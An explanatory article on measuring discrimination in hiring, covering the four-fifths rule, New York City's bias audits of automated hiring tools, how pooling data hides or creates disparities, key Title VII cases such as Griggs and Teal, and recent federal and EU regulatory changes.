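Employment law must specify which differences between applicants an employer may act on. In the United States, the parties to a dispute often compare selection rates first and argue about causes and justifications later.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual comparison is the *four-fifths rule* from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. This is statistical parity with some tolerance, so Simpson's paradox affects it in the same way. Berkeley's 1973 admissions would have failed because the admission rate for women (34.6%) was only 78% of the rate for men (44.3%), although few departments admitted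 significantly fewer women than expected.

The guidelines apply the rule to the selection process for a single job, which avoids some of these errors. They also take into account that applicants are a selected group. A smaller gap can count against an employer that discouraged one group from applying, and a larger gap may not count if special recruiting made the female or minority applicants atypical. But they include no method for calculating a correction.

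If the whole process for a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't examine its separate stages. Under this "bottom line" policy, opposite disparities at two stages can cancel out and go unexamined.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that screen candidates for hiring or promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main measure:

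Impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

In the notice's example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The white rate is the highest, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84. Auditors repeat the calculation by sex and for combinations of sex and race. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.79, for Native American women, but the tool assessed only 17 of them and advanced seven. Advancing one more would raise the ratio to 0.90.

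For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants. But employers choose their own cut-offs. In an example from the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, one employer interviews anyone who scores over five and another considers only those who score nine or more. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If 20 men and eight women score nine or more, the ratio at the stricter employer is 0.40.

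The city does not set a passing score, and an employer may keep using a tool after a bad result unless another law forbids it. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also explains whom an audit can leave out. Auditors may not infer an applicant's sex or race when it is missing, so they exclude these applicants from the ratios and report how many there were. They may also omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover people who never applied, even if software scanned their résumés to select whom to invite and left them out.

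That last exclusion can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a recruiting tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and invites 500 of the men and 250 of the women to apply. If everyone invited applies and a second tool advances half the applicants of each sex, the audited ratio is 1.00. But 25% of the original 1,000 men and 12.5% of the original 1,000 women advance, a ratio of 0.50.

### What pooling can hide or create

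The city lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs, as long as the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The federal guidelines are stricter. They allow evidence from elsewhere when an employer's own numbers are too small, but only if others used the procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances.

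With four invented employers, pooling can produce either kind of error:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Employers 1 and 2 together | 240 of 500 (48%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 1.00 |
| Employer 3 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
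| Employer 4 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Employers 3 and 4 together | 320 of 500 (64%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 0.75 |

Employers 1 and 2 each have a ratio below four-fifths, but both could publish a perfect ratio from a shared audit. The ACLU of Florida warns that pooling "may mask stark disparities." Pooling can also create a disparity that neither employer has. Employers 3 and 4 each advance men and women at equal rates, but their shared audit falls below four-fifths because most of the women applied to the more selective employer.

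### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits. Its figure was more reassuring, with 96% of the 386 ratios across 13 distinct reports above 0.8. The two results are compatible, because each report contained about 30 ratios and averaged about one below 0.8. The small number of audits doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools.

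Pooling made it hard for Gerchick and colleagues to tell how much of an employer's own data an audit used. Some employers' reports contained identical results that seemed to come from the same analysis. They couldn't identify the job for 62% of the audits. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a random number function.

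Missing data were a more general problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues bounded the effect by assuming that everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question. The city's example leaves out 250 such people. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170 of 640 and the ratio 0.51. If it had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Bounded this way, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the assumption that people of unknown race or sex had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else.

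Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement from the department generally.

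### Disparate treatment

A low ratio doesn't by itself establish disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers from treating people worse "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained the ordinary test for this phrase as a counterfactual one, which changes one thing and checks whether the outcome changes.

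The law is broader than that test in one respect. Since 1991, a plaintiff has been able to establish a violation by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. In that case, the employer can avoid paying damages but has still broken the law. A purely counterfactual measure of outcomes would not detect the violation.

Courts accept group statistics as evidence of a pattern of disparate treatment, so they have to choose a reference population. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the city was included and 5.7% if it was not, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62 or 23. The Supreme Court sent the case back partly because the lower court had not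 settled which comparison was right.

Statistics rarely prove intent in one person's case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a constitutional challenge to a Georgia death sentence, the Supreme Court assumed that a study of the state's sentencing was valid. The study had found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, after adjusting for 39 non-racial variables. The Court upheld the sentence 5–4 because the study didn't show that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's case.

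### Griggs and business necessity

A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. A diploma requirement applied to those men would have an impact ratio of 12 / 34 = 0.35.

Schooling was a mediator (race → schooling → transfer), but the Court refused to excuse the gap on that ground. It required the company to show that the diploma was related to the work, and the company could not. Employees it had hired without diplomas before the rule were still doing their jobs satisfactorily.

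Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, but can treat the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

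In causal terms, business necessity determines which mediators an employer may use. Whether a mediator qualifies depends on evidence about the work itself, so calculations on the selection records can't settle it. Under the 1991 law, the employer must supply that evidence.

### Teal and the unequal stage

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a state agency that required a written test for promotion to supervisor. Candidates who failed went no further. From those who passed, the agency chose people partly on experience and recommendations, and apparently also tried to promote enough minority candidates. The Court's opinion gives the numbers:

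| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The agency argued that its overall results favoured Black candidates. The Court rejected this defence five to four, reasoning that Title VII protects each person's opportunity and that promoting some Black candidates did not help those excluded by an unjustified test. The dissenters replied that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the group's overall result should decide it.

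An auditor who saw only the final promotion rates would have missed the test's effect. Records of only the people who passed would have been even more misleading, because Black candidates in them were promoted two and a half times as often as white candidates. After *Teal*, federal agencies could still consider the bottom line when choosing which cases to pursue, but employers could no longer use it as a defence in court.

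### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports that in December the Justice Department issued a final rule that effectively ended this liability under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The administration is also trying to end the annual workforce reports that many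 employers file with the EEOC, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). New York's audits take their race and sex categories from those reports.

Under the opinion, plaintiffs need stronger causal evidence. In the passage quoted by the blog Religion Clause (2026), they must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, "not external factors or other employer practices". Many requirements are also presumed to be job-related, including high-school graduation, which Duke Power failed to justify.

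"Caused" is ambiguous here. Unequal schools caused the difference in diplomas, but the company's rule turned that difference into unequal access to jobs. The plaintiffs in *Griggs* could meet the requirement if they only had to show what the rule added. If the schools instead count as an external factor that defeats the claim, the outcome in *Griggs* is hard to explain. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders object that the opinion departs from Supreme Court precedent and relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined.

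The opinion doesn't repeal the statute. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local laws. Some states are adding their own rules. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

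### The European Union's duty to examine data

The EU's AI Act regulates the data behind a tool more than the tool's selection rates. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include most software for screening job applicants. Providers who train these systems must state their assumptions about what the data measure, check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. They must also identify gaps in the data, which could include the absence of people an earlier filter removed.

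The article sets no ratio or threshold, and a provider could examine its training data carefully without learning how an employer's cut-off affects real applicants. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, postponed it. The new date is December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

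European equality law already applies to employers who use such tools. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none, or justify a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage.

### Simple rates or causal evidence

The case for simple rates is largely practical. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by people who work for an audit firm, accepts New York's choice of the impact ratio because it requires no record of who was truly qualified. Anyone with the counts can check the arithmetic. An employer also can't make a gap disappear by proposing another control variable, as it could if any comparison within finer categories were accepted.

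The same paper calls the ratio a limited and misleading measure of fairness, and recommends counterfactual analysis as well. With software, this is easy to do by resubmitting applications under different names. Such a test addresses disparate treatment more directly than any selection rate, but it doesn't detect rules like Duke Power's, so it can't replace a comparison of rates when the charge is disparate impact.

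Requiring causal evidence in employment discrimination cases often favours the side that doesn't have to provide it. Employers hold the records on job performance, rejected applicants and earlier stages of selection. Missing evidence counts against an employer that must justify a job requirement, but it defeats the applicant if the law presumes the requirement is job-related.

More detailed counts would help without requiring anyone to agree on a causal graph. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes audits in which the published rate and another figure, already computed, supported opposite conclusions. It proposes nine items that every report should disclose. In the pooling example, separate counts for each employer would expose both errors. They would not reveal the women whom the recruiting tool never invited, because New York's audits count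 only applicants.
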